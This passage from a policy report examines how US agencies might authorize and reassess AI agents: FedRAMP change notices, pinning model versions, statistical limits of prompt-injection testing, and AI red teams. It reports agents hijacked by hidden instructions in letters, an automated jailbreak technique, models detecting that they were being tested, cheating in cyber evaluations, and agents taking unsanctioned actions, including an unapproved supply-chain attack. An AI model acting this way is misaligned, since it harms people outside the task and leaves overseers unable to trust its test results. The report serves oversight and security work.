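| A new model version replaces the old one | No | Adaptive | Up to 10 business days afterwards |
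| The vendor revises its system prompt | No | Routine recurring | Never |
| The vendor adds a web search tool that another company runs | Yes, to that company | Transformative | At least 30 business days before |
| The vendor introduces fine-tuning on agency data | Yes, into training | Transformative | At least 30 business days before |
| The vendor relaxes a safety filter | No | Routine recurring or adaptive | Never, or up to 10 business days afterwards |

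The system prompt is the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Suppose the vendor's prompt tells the model to ask before it changes a record, and the vendor deletes that line because commercial customers found the questions annoying. The vendor would consider this a small edit to a text file, but it could matter more to the benefits agency than a new model would. If the agency had written the line itself, the change would fall under the agency's own change procedure instead of FedRAMP's rules.

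The same division applies to tools. The agency connected the tool that emails clinics, so the vendor did not have to give notice, and the agency's official had to decide whether the ATO still covered the system. A vendor's own tool is a transformative change if it brings in another company that receives agency data. A tool that runs code on the vendor's existing servers would probably be an adaptive change, even though it lets a hijacked agent do much more.

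Fine-tuning means training a model further on a customer's own examples. If the vendor adds it after certification, FedRAMP's example about training on federal data clearly applies. But if the certified service already offered fine-tuning, the agency could train a model on 10,000 past claims without the vendor changing its service. The fine-tuned model might repeat details from those claims or behave differently from the model the official approved, and only the agency could check for these problems.

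A safety filter is a separate program that blocks certain requests or answers. The vendor might have a good reason to relax it, for example if it keeps rejecting medical reports that describe injuries from abuse. But the filter might also be catching some of the hidden instructions in claimants' letters. A careful vendor would check for this and send a notice, while a less careful one would treat the change as routine tuning.

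### What a test of data flow misses

The agency gets advance notice of only two of these five changes, the ones that send its data somewhere new. FedRAMP's definitions are broader, and a vendor that took the question about risk profile seriously could give advance notice of all five. But the two AI examples point vendors toward asking where the data goes.

That is a sensible question for a program that protects federal data, but it can produce odd results. Agencies get six weeks' warning if the vendor moves a large amount of their data to another data center, even though the model there gives the same answers as before. But if the vendor installs a model that behaves quite differently and leaves the data in place, agencies may not hear about it until two weeks afterward.

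A model's capabilities can also change without any change in where data goes. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported in September that the new model was OpenAI's first with "critical cybersecurity capability". Five days after the launch, AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced it for commercial customers of Amazon's model service. If Amazon added it to an approved government service without sending data anywhere new, the change would be adaptive under FedRAMP's example. But the benefits agency may have accepted a gateway around its case-file system because the current model could not break through it, and a model with much stronger hacking skills might be able to.

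FedRAMP could fix part of this by adding examples of a replaced model and of a large gain in capability. It could also be more specific about the impact analysis sent with each notice. An October revision of FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) links the classification rule to CM-4, NIST's control on impact analysis. If NIST extends its draft AI note on that control from predictive to generative models and FedRAMP adopts the note, agencies could expect information about the model's behavior in every notice.

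### GovRAMP's different trigger

State and local governments may also get notice when a vendor adds generative AI to a product, wherever the data goes. GovRAMP planned to "implement generative AI as a Significant Change Notification" in the first quarter of 2026, and in January it named this as one of the task force's priorities for the year. Under this plan, if a state stores its case files in a product that had no AI and the vendor adds an assistant, the vendor should notify the state.

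This settles a question that FedRAMP leaves to the vendor's judgment, but it seems better suited to a vendor first adding AI than to later changes. GovRAMP's published plan does not specify whether a vendor must send another notice when it replaces the assistant's model. The self-reporting form that GovRAMP (2026) released in July covers model management, so a state could use it to ask how the vendor handles new versions. But the form will soon be outdated if the vendor fills it in once and then changes models every few weeks.

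### Six weeks' notice and a six-week release cycle

The notice period makes it awkward to treat every new model as transformative, which would be the obvious correction. Thirty business days is six weeks, and some vendors release models about that often. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached Amazon's customers on 5 February 2026, according to AWS's *Claude Opus 4.6 now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Opus 4.7 followed ten weeks later, on 16 April, according to AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7 is now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2026), and AWS (2026) announced Opus 4.8 six weeks after that, on 28 May.

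Suppose the vendor had to treat Opus 4.8 as a transformative change to a government service and wanted to release it on the same day as the commercial version. Memorial Day fell in the six weeks between the releases of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, so the first notice would have been due on 15 April, the day before Opus 4.7 came out. The notice period for Opus 4.8 would therefore have covered all six weeks. Final plans would have been due on 13 May, and updated user documentation for Opus 4.7 would have been due on 29 May, the day after Opus 4.8 replaced it.

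The rules allow notice periods to overlap, so the vendor could keep up this pace if it planned far enough ahead. But it would have to tell every agency customer about a model before announcing it publicly, and perhaps before finishing it. A vendor unwilling to do that could start the notice period on the day of the commercial release, but agencies would then get each model just as commercial customers got the next one. Each transformative change requires four notices, so agencies would also receive about 35 a year from that vendor, and few officials would read the later ones as carefully as the first.

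Treating new models as adaptive has the opposite problem, because the vendor has ten business days after the change to send a notice. If the benefits agency processes a million documents a year, its agent could read about 40,000 in that time. At the earlier rate of one hostile document in 5,000, about eight of those would contain an attack. If the vendor releases a new model every six weeks, the agency could be unaware of the change for a third of the time it uses each model.

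### How far government clouds lag behind

Many agencies already get new models late because they use government clouds, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) GovCloud and Microsoft's Azure Government, which the large providers keep separate from their commercial clouds. The companies have announced dates for some recent models, but too few to show a typical delay.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 became available to commercial AWS customers on 29 September 2025, according to AWS News Feed (2025), and AWS (2025) announced it in GovCloud six weeks later, on 10 November. Opus 4.8 took a little under five weeks to reach GovCloud, arriving on 30 June according to AI Radar's *Claude Opus 4.8 is now available in AWS GovCloud (US)* (2026). Claude Sonnet 5 became available to commercial customers the same day, according to AI Radar, and AWSInsider's *AWS Release Radar* (2026) reported it in GovCloud about three weeks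 later, on 23 July.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 took longer. *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push* (Tarre, 2026) reported the commercial launch on 10 July. AWS added the two cheaper versions to GovCloud on 24 August, without the flagship, Sol (*OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). Azure Government received all three on 9 September, according to Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026). By then OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra.

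A model can be available in a government cloud before it is approved for an agency's sensitive work. AWS's *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026) announced both GPT models for commercial customers on 1 June. Two days later, AWS (2026) added only the older one, GPT-5.4, to GovCloud. Agencies that required FedRAMP High or the Defense Department's IL4 or IL5 had to wait until 25 June, when AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced those approvals.

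Delays were longer in the past. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025) announced approval of the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in May 2025, seven months after Anthropic released the upgraded version that CAISI tested.

The dates don't support blaming the whole delay on security review. On 15 January, Microsoft (2026) announced that GPT-5.2 was available in its classified clouds, which have stricter security requirements. Five months later, in mid-June, the newest model on the retirement schedule that Microsoft publishes for its unclassified government cloud was still GPT-5.1. Providers also have to install models in separate data centers and find enough computing capacity for them. Sanfilippo (2024), an analyst who follows Microsoft, warned in an August 2026 update that the arrival of services in Azure Government "isn't entirely predictable or assured".

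One benefit of the delay for a cautious agency is that commercial customers use each model for three to nine weeks first and may find its worst faults. If FedRAMP succeeds in moving agencies onto the same commercial services as everyone else, those agencies will get new models sooner but lose this unplanned trial period.

### Pinning a version

An agency can avoid unexpected model changes by pinning a version, which means telling the service to keep using one model until the agency chooses another. Microsoft promises that the weights of a generally available model in Azure Government will stay fixed, and that security patches to the software around the model will not affect its output. When an agency pins a model, its official knows which one the ATO covers.

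A pin lasts only until the provider retires the model. Microsoft retires a model 18 months after its commercial launch, even if it reached the government cloud much later. GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, so Microsoft will retire it in May 2027. Microsoft still listed it as new in Azure Government in April 2026, and an agency that adopted it then would have about 13 months to use it. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* guarantees a shorter minimum of one year from that model's launch on the service.

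Microsoft sends a notice at least 60 days before a model retires and tries to offer the replacement in Azure Government about 30 days before. Thirty days is around 21 business days, which is less than the notice FedRAMP requires for a transformative change. Customers can try the replacement in the commercial cloud about 90 days ahead, but the benefits agency would probably have to use invented claims there instead of real medical records. On retirement day, Microsoft automatically moves standard customers to the new model where it can, as it did on 31 March 2026 when it replaced a May 2024 version of GPT-4o with GPT-4.1. Customers with reserved capacity must switch themselves, or their requests will fail.

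Pinning a model also preserves its faults. Microsoft can patch a vulnerable server without affecting the model's answers, but whether a model follows hidden instructions depends largely on its weights, which pinning keeps fixed. Suppose the agency's pinned model follows the hidden instructions in 1 of every 100 hostile letters, and a newer model does so in 1 of every 1,000. If the agency waits another six months to switch and receives 100 such letters in that time, the chance of at least one hijack is about 63 percent with the old model and 10 percent with the new one. Attackers also have more time to practice on a model that stays in service longer.

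Pinning a model version for a long time also makes each switch bigger. Microsoft suggested replacing o3-mini, a small model from January 2025, with GPT-5.1. An agency that did so would have faced many small changes in behavior at once, and staff would have struggled to tell which one had caused a new error.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

Pinning works better if the agency uses the time to test the next model. In a regression test, staff run the old and new versions on the same cases to check whether anything got worse. The benefits agency could keep 500 past claims with known correct outcomes and 300 letters that contain hidden instructions. It would run both models in a copy of the case system, with the same tools and permissions, and compare the entries they made. This would catch a model that had begun closing claims without approval, though how much more it could prove about a new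 version is a separate question.

The official can delegate some reviews to the agency's staff by including a pre-approved change plan in the ATO. The plan would state which changes staff may accept, which tests the new model must pass and when the decision must go back to the official. For example, staff could switch to a new version from the same vendor if it handled the old claims at least as well, resisted at least as many of the hostile letters and needed no new permissions. A new tool, fine-tuning on claimants' files or a large jump in hacking ability would still need the official's decision.

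A change plan fits existing law fairly well. Circular A-130 ties a new authorization to the level of risk the agency agreed to accept, and the plan makes that level concrete. It also resembles the military's continuous ATO. The agency would run the tests itself, so it would not be imposing security requirements on the vendor, which FedRAMP restricts.

Most of the work and expense falls on the agency, which has to write the test cases, keep adding new attacks and pay to run two models at once. A small agency may have nobody who can do this, so a shared set of tests for several benefits agencies would make more sense than each writing its own. The plan can also give false confidence, since a model might pass every test from last year and fail against an attack devised since. The agency can test before the switch only if the old model stays available in the meantime. If a chat product moves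 all its users to a new model at once, the agency can only test afterwards.

### Rollback and veto

Rollback means returning to the old version when the new one causes trouble. It is easier for a model than for many other systems, because the vendor can keep the old weights on its servers and send requests back to them. But those servers cost money, and rollback does not undo what the agent has already done. If the new model wrongly closed 200 claims in its first week, caseworkers would have to find and reopen each one.

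FedRAMP's April 2025 draft encouraged vendors to delay or reverse a change that raised risk beyond their documented limits. It also asked vendors to include a rollback plan in each advance notice and, where possible, to exclude agencies from transformative changes until the agencies opted in. The final 2026 rules include none of these provisions. The draft would also have forbidden a transformative change unless an assessor agreed to it, but the final rules only recommend that an assessor review the plans when human judgment is needed.

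An agency veto would give the official the most control, but FedRAMP has good reasons for opposing it. Suppose 20 agencies share a service, any one of them can block a new version, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of doing so. The chance that at least one blocks the release is about 64 percent. The agencies that didn't object would then have to keep using the old model with its known flaws.

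That argument is weaker when a vendor can run two versions side by side, as Microsoft already does. The benefits agency could refuse a new model for two months without delaying anyone else. The vendor would have to pay to keep the old model available, and it could reasonably charge for this or set a date for withdrawing it.

Without such an option, the agency can only complain or leave. FedRAMP's May 2026 preview of the rules for agencies requires them to review each periodic report for changes that affect the risk they accepted. If they have concerns serious enough to make them stop using the service, they must tell FedRAMP and should tell the vendor. The agency can credibly threaten to leave while the model only drafts letters. Once caseworkers depend on the agent to process claims, switching it off could delay payments, so the official may accept a model that the agency would never have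 chosen.

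## Can an assessor show that an AI system is secure?

Before switching to a new model, the benefits agency can test it on old claims and hostile letters. Its official then has to decide how much to trust a good result. That is rarely difficult with ordinary software, but an assessor can follow the usual procedure with a language model and still have little idea how it will handle the next dishonest letter.

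### What an assessor does now

Assessors examine documents and settings, interview staff, and test. *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems* (NIST SP 800-53A), the guide that sets out these three methods, defines testing as exercising a mechanism under specified conditions and comparing its actual state with the desired state or expected behavior. To check the encryption on an agency's case-file server, an assessor might read the policy, ask an administrator which people can change the settings, and then try to open an unencrypted connection. The control passes if the server refuses the connection.

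One refusal is good evidence because the server follows a fixed rule and will refuse the same connection tomorrow unless somebody changes the setting, which the agency can monitor. The encryption software might still contain an undiscovered flaw, but the assessor has shown that the agency turned it on and that it works.

Assessors also choose how widely to test. NIST defines "basic" coverage as a representative sample, with wider coverage where the agency needs more assurance. For example, an assessor might check 40 of an agency's 400 laptops. Because the agency has a list of them, she can pick the 40 at random and draw conclusions about the rest.

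Neither kind of reasoning works well for a model. The software that runs it usually picks each word partly at random, so the agent might obey a hidden instruction once and ignore the same one the next time. Engineers can remove most of the randomness, but a slightly different letter may still produce a different result. The assessor also cannot draw a representative sample of hostile letters, because attackers have not written most of them yet.

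Documents and interviews don't fill the gap. The vendor's engineers can explain how they trained the model to ignore hidden instructions without knowing how often the training will work on claimants' letters. NIST's guidance allows an assessor to report a measured failure rate instead of a pass, although measuring that rate is difficult. When NIST released a draft of its guide, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), it wrote that assessments are "not about checklists, simple pass/fail results, or generating paperwork".

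### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose the agent ignores the hidden instructions in all 300 of the agency's test letters. If its true failure rate were 1 in 100, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. At the usual 95 percent confidence, the assessor can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1 percent, but not a rate of half a percent. For *n* independent tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is one minus the *n*th root of 0.05, which is close to 3/*n*.

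The table applies this to the 200 hostile letters that the agency might receive in a year.

| Test letters, with no failures | Highest failure rate the result allows | Chance of at least one hijack in 200 real letters at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10 percent | Almost certain |
| 300 | About 1 percent | 87 percent |
| 3,000 | About 0.1 percent | 18 percent |
| 30,000 | About 0.01 percent | 2 percent |

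Running 30,000 tests may be affordable, but writing 30,000 different attacks is much harder. Staff could write 30 letters and have software reword each one a thousand times. But if the model treats all the versions of a letter alike, the 30,000 results contain little more information than the first 30, and the limit goes back to about 10 percent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has released a tool, optstop, that keeps testing where the results are uncertain and stops where they are stable. This saves computing time, but an assessor still needs varied attacks.

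Small samples also make it hard to compare two models. Under the change plan described earlier, the agency's staff could accept a new model if it resisted at least as many of the 300 letters as the old one. Suppose the old model fails on 1 percent of such letters and the new one on 2 percent. The new model would do at least as well as the old one in about one test in five, and staff would then switch to a model that is twice as easy to hijack.

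### Attacks that nobody tried

Even the 1 percent limit applies only to letters like those in the test. When CAISI's testers wrote new attacks for one model, the success rate rose from 11 to 81 percent. Repeating the old attacks any number of times would not have revealed the problem. AISI also found that agents can do more in its evaluations when testers raise the cap on computing, so a clean result from a test with a low cap may not hold against an attacker who uses more computing.

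A model may also detect that it is being tested. AISI ran an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox (a closed test environment) on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that can detect a test might handle hostile letters more carefully during the test than in ordinary work.

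The assessor can be much more certain about the software around the model. If the agent's access token covers one claim, she can use it to request another claimant's file and confirm that the case system refuses. She can also try to email an address outside the clinic directory. Both are ordinary tests of fixed rules, and the results hold however the model behaves.

Her report could combine the two kinds of evidence. AISI has worked on "safety cases", structured arguments that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. For the benefits agency, one part of the argument might be that no letter can make the agent email a file to a stranger, because the email tool rejects unknown addresses. In another part, she would estimate the rate of harm that the rules can't block, such as a wrong diagnosis code, and describe the attacks used to make the estimate.

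### Replacing the checklist with AI attackers

Carroll, who blames much of the delay in military approvals on paperwork and unclear requirements, would also change what assessors do. Once a system met the critical controls set by its official, officials would stop treating the remaining NIST controls as a checklist. AI red teams would instead attack the system continuously and without warning, from development through everyday use.

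Carroll's main reason is a shortage of skilled people. Assessors rarely understand the technology, the mission and the RMF all at once, and she calls the result "compliance theater". Skilled attackers are scarce too, and few of them know the approval process. She would retrain the compliance staff to supervise the AI attackers and check their findings.

At the benefits agency, a red team could try every night to get from a caseworker's computer to the case-file database. If an engineer misconfigured the gateway on Tuesday, the agency might learn of it on Wednesday instead of at the next annual assessment. Programs would pay for the tests with a fixed share of their budgets or a separate item in their cost estimates, and Congress would have to provide the money. Carroll also suggests bonuses for contractors who respond quickly to the red teams' findings.

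She says that the AI attackers' work may be inaccurate, that staff may trust it too readily (automation bias), and that they may stop thinking for themselves, but she argues that assessors who follow checklists they don't understand already have similar problems. The comparison is fair for the quality of the findings, but an AI attacker might also damage the system, which an assessor with a bad checklist is unlikely to do.

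*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organizations. It later examined why one model, Mythos 5, had pursued an unapproved supply-chain attack. If specialists can lose control of a test, the benefits agency should be reluctant to run one next to live claims. It could attack a copy of its system instead, but the copy might lack the mistake that makes the live system vulnerable.

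Some of the remaining controls also cover weaknesses that an attack would not reveal. A red team may find a way into the case-file system without noticing that the agency's backups don't work or that its logs leave out which documents the agent read. The agency would discover both problems only after an incident. An official who dropped those controls would need another way to check the backups and logs.

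### AI agents that share assessments

Carroll also proposes AI "reciprocity agents", which would share security findings between agencies. Reports on approved cloud services are now in separate databases, including FedRAMP's Marketplace, the Defense Department's eMASS and the intelligence community's Xacta, and few programs keep up with new reports. A reciprocity agent would monitor all these databases and send anything new to each program's red team.

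Suppose an assessor for another agency finds a flaw in the cloud service that hosts the benefits agency's model. If civilian agencies joined the scheme, the reciprocity agent would send the finding to the benefits agency's red team, which would test whether an attacker could exploit the flaw there. The official would then learn whether the agency itself was exposed, instead of receiving a general warning.

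To do this, the agent would need access to lists of weaknesses across the government. Carroll considers this pooling of data the most pressing danger. A spy who broke into the agent would know which systems to attack and how. She wants a joint task force from the military, the intelligence community and civilian agencies to govern it. Possible safeguards include disguising the names of systems and units, having people review data before it leaves, and regularly attacking the agent to see whether it leaks data.

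Prompt injection makes the last safeguard especially important, because the agent would read reports from many contractors and someone could hide an instruction in one of them. Carroll would start with a trial on low-impact, unclassified systems and permanently exclude nuclear command and control. A trial could show whether the agent matches findings to the right systems. It would reveal less about how well the agent withstands a determined spy, because low-impact systems contain little worth stealing.

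### How well AI can attack a network

The best recent evidence on whether AI could do a red team's work comes from a test that AISI ran in November on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated network that a model has to break into). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results. AISI had planted a way into its earlier ranges but did not plant one in Zero Energy. According to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it wanted to know whether models could find their own route through a network whose design security experts had reviewed.

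Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building and securing it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. The models worked without human help.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
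|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

The conditions were easier than a real attack in several ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the network had automated defenses but no staff watching for intruders. The network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, though it did not give them any passwords. AISI had also turned off OpenAI's safeguards against hacking.

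Most of these conditions matter less for a red team than for a criminal. The benefits agency could give its own attacker a starting point inside the network and tell its security staff not to interfere. The agency would need a version of the model that does not refuse to hack, which OpenAI offers only to a small group of approved security users. At the median price, a weekly GPT-6.2 Astra run would cost about $8,700 a year and a nightly one about $61,000. These figures exclude the cost of building a copy of the agency's network and paying people to check the findings.

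An assessor who used GPT-5.6 Sol to test the Zero Energy network in August would have found no way in and might have passed it. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded in every completed run on the same network. AISI notes that the older model might have succeeded with more time or different prompts, so the assessor's result would have reflected the limits of the tester more than the strength of the defenses.

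Red teams that use the newest models will also miss things. The security company Irregular tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, and solved none of the "elite" ones. An agency should take seriously any flaw that such a model finds, but it shouldn't assume that a system is safe because the model found nothing.

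Someone also has to confirm what the AI attacker reports. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An AI attacker that cheated might report a break-in that depended on a mistake in the test setup, and engineers would waste time on it while a real flaw went unfixed.

### Network flaws and manipulated models

In the Zero Energy test, the models were the attackers, so the results don't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra would follow an instruction hidden in a doctor's letter. A model that is excellent at breaking into networks could be easy or hard to trick, so the benefits agency needs to know both how well the model can attack and how easily it can be tricked.

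Network flaws that a red team finds are easier to fix than flaws in the model's behavior. If an AI attacker gets through the gateway because of an old password, the agency can change the password and repeat the attack to confirm that it fails. If the agent obeys a hidden instruction, the agency can block that sentence, but an attacker can reword it. The vendor could train the model to resist such instructions better, but the assessor would then have to measure the failure rate again, because training that fixes one weakness may create another.

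AI can also help find this second kind of weakness. In February, AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates "universal jailbreaks", text that gets a model to ignore its safeguards across many requests. AISI reports that the technique works against the best-defended systems. It would need some adapting to test the benefits agency's agent, because jailbreaks come from the user, while an attack on the agent could arrive in a claimant's letter.

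A successful attack of either kind proves that a weakness exists. To show that a model resists manipulation, an assessor would have to show that no practical wording works, and neither people nor AI attackers can try every wording. Carroll's red teams could therefore give the agency's official much better evidence about the gateway and the case-file system than about the model. For the model, they could produce a larger and more current set of failures, which the official could use to estimate a failure rate.

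### The Defense Department's model assessment team

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires the defense secretary to set up a team, led by the department's chief digital and AI officer, by 1 June 2026. The team must write a standard framework for assessing AI models by 1 June 2027. The framework will cover performance standards, testing procedures, documentation of how developers built each model, security requirements including FedRAMP's, and how long an assessment stays valid.

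That last item could settle a question that NIST and FedRAMP leave open. If the framework made an assessment valid for only one version of a model, the department would need a new assessment each time it replaced the model. If the framework made assessments valid for two years, an assessment might outlast the model by many months.

The department must use the framework to assess every "major" AI system by 1 January 2028. A system is major if it has at least 500 users a year, supports military operations or the department's other work, and is part of a high-impact system or one whose compromise would do serious harm. GenAI.mil easily has enough users, but an assessor could examine it without looking at most of the agents built on it, because an agent that one employee built and shared with 20 colleagues has too few users to count as major.

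The dates are late for such a fast-moving technology. Microsoft plans to retire GPT-5.1 in May 2027, the month before the framework is due. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* discusses the act's assessment teams alongside a January memorandum from Secretary Hegseth. The memorandum has a "30-day AI Model Parity requirement", under which the department is to get new models within 30 days of release. An assessment that takes longer would have to continue after people started using the model.

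In *Five AI policy wins in the NDAA*, the advocacy group ARI welcomes section 1533 because it thinks oversight of military AI "can't be ad hoc". A shared framework would at least let officials compare models on the same tests. But the section does not specify what happens to a system that does badly, and it does not require a good result for an ATO. Congress asked for a briefing within 30 days of each milestone, not a public report, so outsiders may not learn how far the team has got.

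Under Section 1533, the framework must also include procedures for using model assessments by agencies outside the department to meet its requirements, so those assessments could become evidence for approving a system. CAISI is an obvious candidate to provide them because it already evaluates models, sometimes jointly with AISI. This year the two found that the Kimi K3 model trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability.

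An official can put such an evaluation in an authorization package now, but no step in the RMF calls for one. The evaluation would also cover only part of what the official needs to know, because a test of how well a model hacks, or even of how often it obeys hidden instructions in a simulated office, cannot account for the benefits agency's tools and permissions. CAISI could test each new model once for everyone, and each agency's assessor could then focus on the barriers around it. Section 1533 applies only to the Defense Department, so the benefits agency would need OMB or FedRAMP to arrange something similar.

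### Can an official accept a risk that nobody can estimate?

One view is that an official does not need proof that a model is secure, because signing an ATO means accepting the remaining risk. Officials already accept risk without reliable figures. Nobody can tell the benefits agency how likely a caseworker is to sell medical records, or how many undiscovered flaws its database contains. Carroll argues that the current system "already accepts significant risk". If officials insisted on a proven failure rate, they would approve no language models, and claimants would wait longer for decisions.

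The opposing view is that nobody can knowingly accept a risk without some idea of its size. If the official cannot tell whether the agency's agent will send out the wrong file once in ten years or once a day, signing does not mean the official has knowingly accepted the risk. Claimants would bear most of the harm, and they did not agree to it. The comparison with older software is also imperfect, because agencies have decades of experience with dishonest employees and faulty databases, while a vendor may replace a model before anyone has learned how often it fails.

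Each view is more convincing for some systems than for others, because risk depends on the possible damage as well as the chance of failure. Suppose the agency's permissions limit each hijack to a single claim. With 200 hostile letters a year, attackers could corrupt at most 200 claims even if every attack worked. The official can weigh that limit against the time saved without knowing how often the model fails. If the agent can open every file, one successful attack could expose every claimant. The failure rate then matters a great deal, and even 30,000 clean tests could not rule out a 2 percent chance of a hijack each year.

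The official would still rely on the barriers that limit the damage. An assessor can test those barriers in the ordinary way, but the Zero Energy results suggest that a network that withstands one model may fail against another released two months later. The official could therefore require in the ATO that a red team attack the barriers again whenever a model with much stronger hacking skills comes out, even if the agency does not plan to use it.
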